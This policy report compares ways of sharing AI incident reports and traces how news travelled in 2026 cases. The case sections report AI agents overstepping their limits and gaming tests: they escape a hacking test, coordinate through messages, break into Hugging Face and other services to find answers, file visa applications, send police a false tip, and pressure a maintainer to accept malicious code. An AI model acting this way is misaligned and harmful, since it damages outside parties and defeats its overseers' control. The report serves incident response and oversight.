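Members would also preserve evidence, including the prompts, the agent's steps, the tools it used, its permissions, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools, works like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. System providers often build the harness, so an exchange that admits only developers would miss some of the best records.

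SAFE's reviews would also cover the supply chain. One question in the draft is whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner undermined a control the company relied on. For example, a testing contractor might leave open an internet connection that the developer believed was closed.

SAFE would look for recurring failures across many such reviews and recommend ways to prevent them. For agents that reach real systems by mistake, the draft's suggestions include blocking outgoing connections by default, listing the targets an agent may access, and stopping the agent automatically when its permission is unclear. SAFE might also publish reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks, which a small system provider could adopt without learning whose incident prompted them.

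The draft recommends that no vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings, and that the same process apply to open and proprietary AI. This independence matters because NVIDIA founded the alliance, helped write the draft and sells software for running agents. The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation's governance on 2 September helps, but independence will depend more on the people who would run SAFE's reviews.

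OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it launched (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members in September, and that Dario Amodei had attributed Anthropic's decision to his concern that people could turn open-weight models into weapons. Either company might still join SAFE, since the draft invites developers in general. If neither does, SAFE's duties won't bind two of the developers whose agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

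The draft also has no formal safe harbour. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity teams' existing habit of sharing, and Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But he said this within days of publication, before anyone had to report anything. A company's lawyers may object more strongly when they see the first four-day report. SAFE would also leave members' existing contracts in force, including their confidentiality clauses.

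In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE seems to remain a proposal, and there are no results to assess.

### FLARE-AI and the forms it tries to connect

The Forum and SAFE depend largely on companies reporting their own problems, but outsiders find many flaws first. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central organisation to sort outsiders' reports and coordinate among everyone concerned. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, using a form that sends reports through existing channels.

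Longpre and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the systems belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The others include CISA, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for software flaws.

The systems have little in common. Their forms range from seven fields to 53, and only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Most record the model's name but have no standard field for its version or how the reporter accessed it, although developers said they need both. The same model can behave differently on its maker's website and inside another company's product, so if a report gives only the name "Claude", the developer may not know where to look.

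Eight of the 12 developers coordinate in some way with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models asked Longpre's team where to send it, and were usually told to fill in several different forms. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, many jailbreaks end up on social media instead of being reported through forms.

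An analyst at the hiring-tool company could use FLARE-AI to report the career-gap fault, because every kind of flaw is in scope. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm? (Yes, if applicants have lost jobs.)
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it? (Probably not, so the form skips its questions about attackers.)
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material? (No. If it did, the form would direct her to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime.)

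She then fills in up to 30 fields, six of which are required. When she names the model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the model's developer and other suitable recipients, such as incident databases. It sends the same report to each recipient she chooses, in a format that computers can sort. She can also download the report and send it herself.

FLARE-AI has no central archive and stores a report only if the reporter asks it to send the report somewhere. This protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal. But if 40 hiring companies reported the same fault, FLARE-AI wouldn't detect the pattern. The people running one of the databases that received the reports would have to spot it.

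The bigger gap is in who receives the reports. They go to developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators, but not to other companies with hiring tools built on the same model or to the employers that use those tools. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through the supply chain, for instance when one company adapts another's model. For now, the analyst can send a warning upstream much more easily than she could receive one from upstream.

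FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports in the form a regulator requires. Several organisations have committed to receive its reports, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to its design. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. It is still unknown whether the finished form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

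### MITRE and proposals for public exchanges

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, helped with FLARE-AI and also takes incident reports. Its form is part of ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and accepts reports of incidents involving any company's AI. The form is the longest of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues studied, with 15 required fields, and it doesn't allow anonymous reports. MITRE shares and coordinates reports with other organisations but offers no way to publish them.

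That suits a security team with a day to spare better than a recruiter who only suspects a problem. Longpre and colleagues think that MITRE, CERT and CISA have powerful systems for coordinating software fixes, and that people who report AI flaws do not yet make full use of them.

Governments may also set up their own exchanges. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents so that lessons from serious ones would reach beyond the country or company where they happened (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

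### Closed and open membership, with one shared flaw

Suppose a single jailbreak works on the models of eight developers, including all six Forum members. Companies have built 400 products on these models, 300 of them on the members' models.

If a Forum member finds the jailbreak, it can send the exact wording to the other five the same day. The legal terms are already in place, the recipients know how to test the wording, and each has its own secrets that it wants the others to protect. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the wording, as assumed earlier, the chance of a leak is about 5%. If all six firms block the jailbreak within two days, the makers of 300 products are safer even though they were never told about it.

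The other 100 products stay vulnerable because their two developers don't know about the jailbreak. An attacker who finds it blocked on one model can try another. The Forum's plan to include more frontier developers would help if those two qualify and want to join.

SAFE could reach more of the people concerned than the Forum's agreement does, but reporting might start later. A jailbreak that a company discovers in its own tests doesn't clearly meet any of the SAFE draft's main triggers for reporting. The duty to report would apply more clearly once someone used the jailbreak to make an agent steal data or break into a server. The victim might well be a deployer, which could itself report the attack as a SAFE member but can't use the Forum's agreement to tell the Forum's members.

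SAFE would then have to decide how much to tell its members. If it sent the exact wording to 120 members, the same 1% risk per member would make the chance of a leak about 70%. Staged disclosure would lower that risk, but writing a notice that helps defenders without teaching attackers takes time, so wide membership slows sharing somewhat even when everybody cooperates.

If an independent researcher finds the jailbreak, FLARE-AI is the obvious choice. Eight forms at 40 minutes each would take her more than five hours. One FLARE-AI report could go to all eight developers, whether or not they belong to the Forum, as long as each accepts reports. But the developers don't know her, so each has to check that the jailbreak is real before acting. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system if it lacked proper access controls, and a hundred convincing fake reports would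 delay verification of the genuine one.

A warning can reach companies that belong to no exchange. Matias and Zhang point out that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Knowing roughly how the break-in had happened was apparently enough to make people check.

In staged disclosure, the closed exchange could keep the wording while the open one sends out the notice. Amazon and Microsoft could connect the two, since they belong to both the Forum and the alliance behind SAFE. But the Forum's nine permitted uses don't currently include passing another member's information to an outside exchange. The Forum says it wants its sharing to work alongside other schemes, and it could add a tenth use that lets any member send such a notice without naming the member that found the flaw.

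## Case reports: who learned what, and when

The existing exchanges publish little about the reports they handle, so the best evidence on how incident information travels comes from individual cases. In 2026, several companies disclosed incidents with enough dates to trace how the news passed from one party to the next. Most involved AI agents that went outside a test and reached somebody else's computers. This section also includes an ordinary data breach at a supplier for comparison.

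### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's view as of 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents had broken in. The table combines both accounts with later announcements.

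| Date | What someone learned | Who learned it | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training are leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules | A team inside OpenAI | Its own observation |
| 27 June | Agents in the hacking test are moving around the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue | A monitoring tool |
| 5 July | Agents have taken control of a program that delivers software packages | OpenAI's incident team | Monitoring, after an outage |
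| 6 July | That program has an unknown flaw | JFrog, the vendor | OpenAI |
| By 16 July | An AI agent system has broken in | Hugging Face | Its own detection |
| By 16 July | The same, with the attacker's model unknown | Law enforcement and the public | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI wants to know whether its data is affected | Hugging Face | OpenAI, as a customer |
| 20 July | The attacker was OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Each other |
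| 21 July | The same | The public, including other developers | OpenAI |
| After 20 July | The same | The EU's AI Office, law enforcement and other authorities | OpenAI |
| By 27 July | A repaired version of the program is available | JFrog's other customers | JFrog |
| 28 July | The agents also used accounts on four other services | The public; OpenAI was still notifying the services | OpenAI |
| 10 August | The incident fell below California's reporting threshold | State legislators | A state official |
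| 26 August | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June | The public | OpenAI |
| 16 September | Agents had also probed Hugging Face in May | The public | An outside researcher, through Reuters |

The first warning didn't reach the right people within OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand what the messages meant, although another team had seen some of this in late May. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. If that team's observations had reached the leaders, OpenAI might have kept the tests switched off.

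#### The software vendor

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, the JFrog program that the agents had taken over. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that OpenAI reported the flaws "immediately". OpenAI reported a flaw on 6 July, the day after its incident team found the damage, so "immediately" is fair if the count starts from that discovery. But agents had been exploiting that flaw since 26 June, and had used another weakness in the same program in late May.

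By 27 July JFrog had repaired its cloud service and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile found more flaws in Artifactory, and OpenAI reported those too. JFrog presents this as a success, which is in its interest, but the warning did get from one customer to JFrog and then to its other customers within about three weeks.

#### How the two companies found out

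Hugging Face detected the break-in without help. It promised to contact any affected partners and customers directly, and advised all its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. But it didn't know which company's model had attacked it, so it couldn't warn the only company that could stop the agents.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model running on their own computers. Hugging Face said it was sharing this experience with the providers concerned.

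OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July because it was worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI owned the agents behind the attack, but it was asking the victim whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

Two days later, a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its hacking test. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI realised only then that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in.

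Neither company could easily have worked this out alone, because OpenAI hadn't connected the stolen credentials it held to the break-in, and Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in but no confirmed culprit. If Hugging Face had found the server name by 16 July, privately sending the large developers a list of the attacker's servers could have ended the search four days earlier. The list would have contained nothing about Hugging Face's customers and very little about its weaknesses.

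#### The public and other developers

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, one day after making the connection. It called its findings preliminary and didn't mention the warning signs from May and June. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date and published it 36 days after the first statement.

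Hugging Face's technical account came out about a week after OpenAI's first statement and added some of the missing information. OpenAI had said that its models were only trying to solve the test. A later article in Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face's account supplied evidence for this, so a victim's records can support a developer's claims as well as contradict them.

Rival developers could read the public statement on 21 July. OpenAI may have warned some of them privately through the Frontier Model Forum, but at most about a day earlier, unless it had shared what it saw in May or June. That earlier information would have been more useful to rivals because it concerned agents getting out of a test, which could happen at any company that ran similar tests.

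One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale to OpenAI's business customers, so a system provider that had built an agent on it would want to know whether its agent might do the same. OpenAI explained in the technical report that the commercial version runs with safeguards that the test had left out. A customer who read only the first headlines could easily have missed this.

#### Owners of other accounts

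The agents also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI disclosed this on 28 July, a week after its first statement, and said it would keep notifying the service owners directly. Account holders may then depend on those services to tell them.

One agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was secure, which is reassuring for its other customers, but the affected customer also needed to know what had run in its application and whether to rebuild it. An accurate notice sent only to the service can fail to reach the affected party.

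#### Authorities

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

At a California legislative committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation, and members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records, with little success. A short confidential report in July could have given officials information that they instead had to request afterwards.

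#### What the outside investigators could examine

Three outside researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July.

That period begins a month after OpenAI staff first noticed something wrong and ends a week before OpenAI told Hugging Face. Mission Local also reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the problem. Their findings are independent evidence of what the agents did, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI for information about who inside the company knew what, and when.

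#### The activity in May

The technical report turned out to be incomplete. On 16 September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and tested the site for weaknesses as early as May. According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that on 13 May agents had used two accounts to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's report had described an agent using one exposed token that day to look for a file.

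OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had already disclosed the events of 13 May and had told Hugging Face about them privately. If so, the victim may have known more than the public did, as it should. The date of the private notice matters because a message in May could have put Hugging Face on guard, while one in August could only have helped it complete its records.

Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI might have prevented the larger attack if it had noticed the activity in May. Stopping the agents at OpenAI probably would have prevented it, but only warning Hugging Face might not have. The agents found the credentials they used in July much later than the May activity, and they exploited flaws that Hugging Face didn't know it had. There is also no evidence that the activity on 13 May led to a break-in.

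### Government bodies as the affected party

Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications with the State Department in May and August. Anthropic itself told the government and disclosed the episode publicly in October. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had remained secure.

The public disclosure came about five months after the first application and about two months after the last. Both intervals combine the time Anthropic took to notice the applications with the time it then took to tell anyone. Noticing probably took longer than telling, because somebody who had noticed the applications in May would presumably have changed the test before August.

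In another Anthropic case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so detection took about two months and notification perhaps another week or two. The police criticised the whole delay. That was fair, because a false lead wastes detectives' time until someone corrects it, whether the delay is in detection or notification.

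Hoefer concludes from this episode that an incident involves several delays. A legal deadline usually starts at discovery, so a 72-hour rule would have shortened the week or two Anthropic took after discovery, but not the two months before it. Better monitoring would have helped the police more than a stricter deadline would have.

The police and the State Department also had little chance of discovering the cause themselves, because an incomplete form or a mistaken tip looks much like something a person might send. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see that automated agents had attacked it. If a false tip names a suspect, that person is an affected party too, and may have no way of learning that the accusation came from an AI model.

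Australia's government complained of a similar delay. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public after a telephone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said the company had taken too long to reveal it. Few victims can speak directly to a developer's chief executive. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

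### Tests run by outside evaluators

In October, AI agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, to find answers that did not exist. The evaluation company Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task. Nobody was harmed. Both organisations published accounts on 13 November.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes how frank the accounts were. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Neely, a consultant, thinks both sides stayed honest because each knew the other would publish, but concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

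The argument works when both sides know about the incident. Hugging Face's announcement put similar pressure on OpenAI, which could hardly have stayed silent for long once the two companies had compared records. The argument doesn't help a victim who doesn't know whose agent was responsible or who hasn't noticed the incident.

Epoch proposed three minimum standards for organisations that test AI: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

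*Consent* works when a tester can predict the targets. Trajectory's agents were looking for answers to an Epoch benchmark, so Trajectory might have expected them to try Epoch's website. It could have asked Epoch for permission and given it an emergency phone number. OpenAI didn't expect its agents to reach any outside company, so it had nobody to ask. It could still have listed the organisations that hosted material related to its tests, which would have included Hugging Face.

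*Active monitoring* would do the most to shorten the delays in these cases. Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the website, but they went back to the live site twice. A redirection isn't enough if nobody checks it afterwards. Epoch would have benefited from a message after the first attempt, when it could still watch for the second.

*Full reporting* leaves open who should receive the report. Epoch needed to know what the agents had tried on its website. The developers of the agents' models needed the conversation records, including the instruction never to give up, to use in training and testing. A public report is useful to other evaluators, but it's a poor substitute for giving Epoch and the developers the information they each needed.

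An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, involved three such parties. In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer to accept it. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October, and Anthropic published its own assessment that month. Three months would be far too long for the maintainer to wait for a warning, since people might install the code as soon as the project accepted it. Anthropic needed the test records more than it needed to be told quickly, unless other customers were running the same model with similar freedom.

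Sometimes several developers use the same evaluator. Irregular, a security company, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked into other organisations. Anthropic disclosed its incidents first, and Meta followed a week later. Irregular's spokesperson said that Meta's incident involved the same problem in the test environment. Google's incidents happened in May, and ABC News reports that the company disclosed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

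This resembles a fault in the AI value chain, with the testing company, Irregular, upstream of three rival developers. Each developer could see its own incident, while Irregular could compare all of them. If Irregular had notified every client when it found the first problem, the other clients could have checked their own tests without asking a competitor for anything. The outside organisations that the models hacked had no contract with Irregular, so they would still have needed a separate warning.

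### A data breach at a supplier

A data breach is a more familiar kind of incident, and in this case the company already had a routine for warning its business customers. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to study activity on its API website. Other companies use the API to connect to OpenAI's models. The data included customers' names and email addresses but not their passwords or anything they had sent to the models.

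According to OpenAI's notice, Mixpanel learned of the attacker on 9 November, told OpenAI it was investigating, and shared the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published the notice the next day, 17 days after Mixpanel's discovery, and began contacting the affected organisations and users directly. For 16 of those days, OpenAI did not have the data it needed to identify the affected customers.

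Customers could act on the warning, for example by watching for fraudulent emails that used their details. OpenAI could also reach them easily, because the stolen records listed the people to contact. Companies had years of practice in sending such letters because of data-breach laws.

A change in a model's judgement has none of these advantages. If OpenAI found that an update had made a model score job applicants lower for career gaps, its records would show which companies had called the model, but not necessarily which of them used it to rank applicants. It could still write to all of them, and the Mixpanel notice shows that a developer can reach its business customers within a day when it decides they need to know.

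### Delay, completeness and who heard late

The gaps below aren't strictly comparable, because each case has a different set of known dates.

| Case | Longest gap with known dates | First to publish | Who heard late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About eight weeks, from OpenAI staff seeing agents online to OpenAI telling Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Owners of accounts on other services; Hugging Face, if the private notice about May came later |
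| Visa applications | About five months, from the first application to public disclosure | Anthropic | Probably the State Department |
| False police tip | About two months, from the tip to its detection | Anthropic | Philadelphia police |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | At most six weeks, from the test to publication | Both, on the same day | Other evaluators |
| UK AI Security Institute | About three months, from the test to a published investigation | The institute and Anthropic, in the same month | Other developers and evaluators |
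| Mixpanel | 16 days, from discovery to OpenAI receiving the data | OpenAI | OpenAI's business customers |

Once the companies understood what had happened, they usually told the affected organisation quickly. OpenAI took a day each to tell JFrog and Hugging Face. Most of the delay came earlier, when staff didn't notice an event, misjudged it, or didn't connect it with a problem someone else was having. A rule about whom to notify can't help much at that stage, but a rule requiring staff to report unexplained activity to one person might.

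The early notices were also useful despite being incomplete. The first message gave Hugging Face the list of stolen credentials it needed. Hugging Face didn't need the explanation of why OpenAI's training had produced such persistent agents, which took five weeks to write up and mainly interested other developers, researchers and regulators.

The public account was more complete when someone other than the developer held evidence. Hugging Face's records and Wiedermann-Moeller's search both added to it. In the RubyGems incident, 李 relays Reuters' report that OpenAI staff realised their agents might be involved only after a group called the Nightingale Collective published its findings. Outsiders can help a developer discover its own incidents, but only if they can see traces of them.

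Most large organisations with security teams were contacted directly. Individual account holders and owners of small websites were a lower priority, and some may be impossible to reach. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a dormant German wiki in May. If nobody maintains a site, a notice sent to it may go unread, so the company that hosts it would have to act instead.

### Incidents that never became public

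When KQED covered the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped its limits. KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had no such incidents. Google had already had one in May, so ranking developers by the number of incidents they had disclosed would have wrongly given it a clean record.

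Public cases can't show how common each kind of incident is, because some kinds are much easier to discover. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 20 reach another company's computers and 80 stay inside the developer's. If 80% of the first group and 5% of the second become public, the public will know of 16 incidents from the first group and 4 from the second. Four-fifths of the known cases will then involve an outside victim, although only a fifth of all the incidents did.

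The delays we know about are probably also shorter than average, because some slow disclosures haven't happened yet. Suppose two incidents happen on the first day of every month from July to November, and developers disclose one after a month and the other after six months. By 1 December, the public has heard about all five of the quick disclosures and none of the slow ones. The average delay appears to be one month, when it is really three and a half. Some incidents from this autumn may not become public until next spring.

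It is also unclear whether developers handled the cases that never became public better or worse than the known ones. Journalists and researchers exposed some of the known cases after a developer had missed them or kept quiet, which makes developers' record look bad. Other cases are public because a company chose to explain what happened, and companies that do so may be more careful than average.

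None of the agent cases shows whether developers privately warn the companies that build on their models about a fault in ordinary use. The agents left traces on other people's servers that victims and researchers could investigate, but the career-gap fault would leave no such traces. To learn how developers handle faults like that, a researcher would need the developers' internal incident logs and a record of when, if ever, they told customers about each fault.

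## What other industries show about sharing incident reports

Airlines, hospitals and software companies have exchanged incident reports for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They concentrated on the United States, and describe a reporting system by seven choices:

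- its goal, either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or people's rights
- how close to causing harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the report, investigating or imposing a fine

Who receives an incident report depends largely on the report's purpose. Companies usually file mandatory reports with regulators, while bodies with no power to punish usually run the systems meant for learning from incidents. Wei and Heim found few systems that try to both enforce rules and support learning, because companies volunteer less information when they expect a fine. A country that wants to do both may need two reporting channels.

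Other industries also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Pesticide reporting involves farm workers, poison centres, doctors, hospitals and several government agencies, because the harm can appear a long way from the manufacturer.

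People mostly complain to the company that sold them the product or service. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Complaints about AI products will probably follow the same pattern, so the system provider will receive many that don't reach the developer or the authorities.

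The comparison with AI is limited because most of the systems that Wei and Heim examined don't accept reports about both safety and rights, and the fault in the hiring case is mainly about rights. Unfair rejections are also harder to notice than an aircraft crash because they may show up only in statistics.

### Aviation: a neutral recipient and protected reporters

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA created a confidential reporting programme after the crash investigation exposed this lack of information sharing, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the US pilots' association AOPA.

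Aviation safety reports go to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. Under the procedure in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what went wrong. NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then removes other identifying details, promptly sends urgent warnings to the FAA and other interested parties, and publishes periodic findings for the industry and the public. But reports of crimes and accidents go to the authorities with the names left in.

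The FAA can't use the other reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the reporter:

- broke the rule by accident
- did not commit a crime, cause an accident or show a lack of competence
- had no violation on record in the previous five years
- sent NASA a report within ten days

AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this waiver. NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* says the programme processed its 500,000th report around 2001, and Wei and Heim put the total at more than two million.

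Denmark's experience gives some idea of how much confidentiality matters, which those totals don't show, because its rules have both weakened and strengthened confidentiality. In 1997 a freedom of information law required the Danish regulator to release the contents of its reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, records that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level.

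Parliament then passed a law in 2001 that made reporting mandatory and confidential and protected reporters from prosecution. Flight reports rose by more than 75% in the first two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), but the new duty to report may account for part of the rise. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence about confidentiality, because it came after reports stopped being secret, while the duty to report apparently stayed the same.

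Prosecution seems to have a similar effect. In 1998 a Delta airliner abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court over the incident. The court didn't punish them, but controllers' reports fell by 50%, according to Moxon in FlightGlobal. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern more widely. They write that reports increase when a system becomes confidential and drop sharply, or almost stop, when exposure threatens the people who file them. In the United States, controllers filed far more reports under a voluntary programme than before, and officials found the reports more candid and detailed (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations*).

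More reports do not automatically make flying safer, but the Danish regulator used them to find that aircraft were entering runways without permission mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. It ran a safety campaign, and reported incidents of this kind in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006. The campaign may have caused the drop, but it is also possible that pilots simply reported fewer incidents.

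Denmark's regulator also gives different recipients different information. Airports receive data on bird strikes, airport safety teams learn about runway incidents, and airlines get analyses comparing them with other operators. The public gets an anonymized annual summary.

Under another Danish rule, if a pilot reports a situation that a controller caused, the controller remains protected only by reporting it too (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024). Reports are due within 72 hours, so neither can safely wait to see what the other does. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers at the developer and at the hiring-tool company, as long as each reported what they knew about a shared fault.

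The aviation model fits individual engineers much better than it fits AI companies. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, but it would be hard to keep one of six leading AI developers anonymous, particularly if the report described an unusual test. The aviation model also protects a person's licence, whereas an AI developer mostly fears lawsuits and lost customers. Wei and Heim add that AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing, have almost no labour unions to help run such programmes, and sell to far more industries than an aircraft maker.

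Even railways, which have more in common with aviation, had trouble copying its reporting system. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality evidently don't help if companies see nothing useful in return.

Some writers still want to bring the aviation approach into EU law. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reports under the AI Act from liability and to create independent investigators. Creating investigators looks easier, because they could work without any promise of immunity for companies. The Hugging Face case showed how much depends on what outsiders are allowed to examine.

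### Cybersecurity: exchanges among rivals and shared components

Banking, electricity and other industries have *information sharing and analysis centres*, through which competitors warn each other about attacks. A bank might report the internet address of a server that someone is using to steal passwords. The centre passes the address on, often without naming the bank, and the other members block it. This works partly because members face the same attackers and the address reveals very little about the bank's business.

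Members commonly mark a warning with a colour from the *Traffic Light Protocol* to show how far recipients may pass it on. Recipients may not share a red warning with anyone else. They may share an amber warning with colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, a green one with the wider community, and a clear one with anyone. The chatbot platform could forward an amber warning to the hiring-tool company without first asking the developer's lawyers.

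When a flaw is in a widely used component, it is harder to tell everyone affected. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that other programs use to record their activity. Its volunteer maintainers prepared a fix, but the flaw became public about two weeks after the report, and attackers began using it at once. The maintainers had no list of the products that contained Log4j, and many companies didn't know whether they used it, because it often came inside software they had bought.

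*Coordinated disclosure* deals with part of this problem: a body such as CERT extends staged disclosure to all known makers of affected products. For affected products that nobody has identified, governments now encourage a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components inside a product. Buyers can search their lists as soon as a public warning appears. If AI products came with a similar list naming the model and its version, an employer could tell within minutes whether a notice about a model might apply to its hiring tool.

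A product with the vulnerable version of Log4j needs the update, but a product with the faulty model may or may not reject people unfairly, depending on how its maker instructs the model and uses the answers. Finding the model in a product is therefore not enough, and the makers would have to test their own products. Wei and Heim also point out that developers can often patch a security flaw, while a fault in how a model behaves may be harder to remove.

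In cybersecurity, the measured effects of incident reporting come from laws that require it. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%. Complaints are only a rough measure of theft, but the results suggest that reporting to an authority that can punish companies may make them more careful, even though it makes them less willing to volunteer information.

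Too many separate reporting requirements can undo some of the benefit. In the United States, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center instead takes a single report of an oil spill or railway accident and forwards it to the agencies concerned.

### Data protection: notice along a chain

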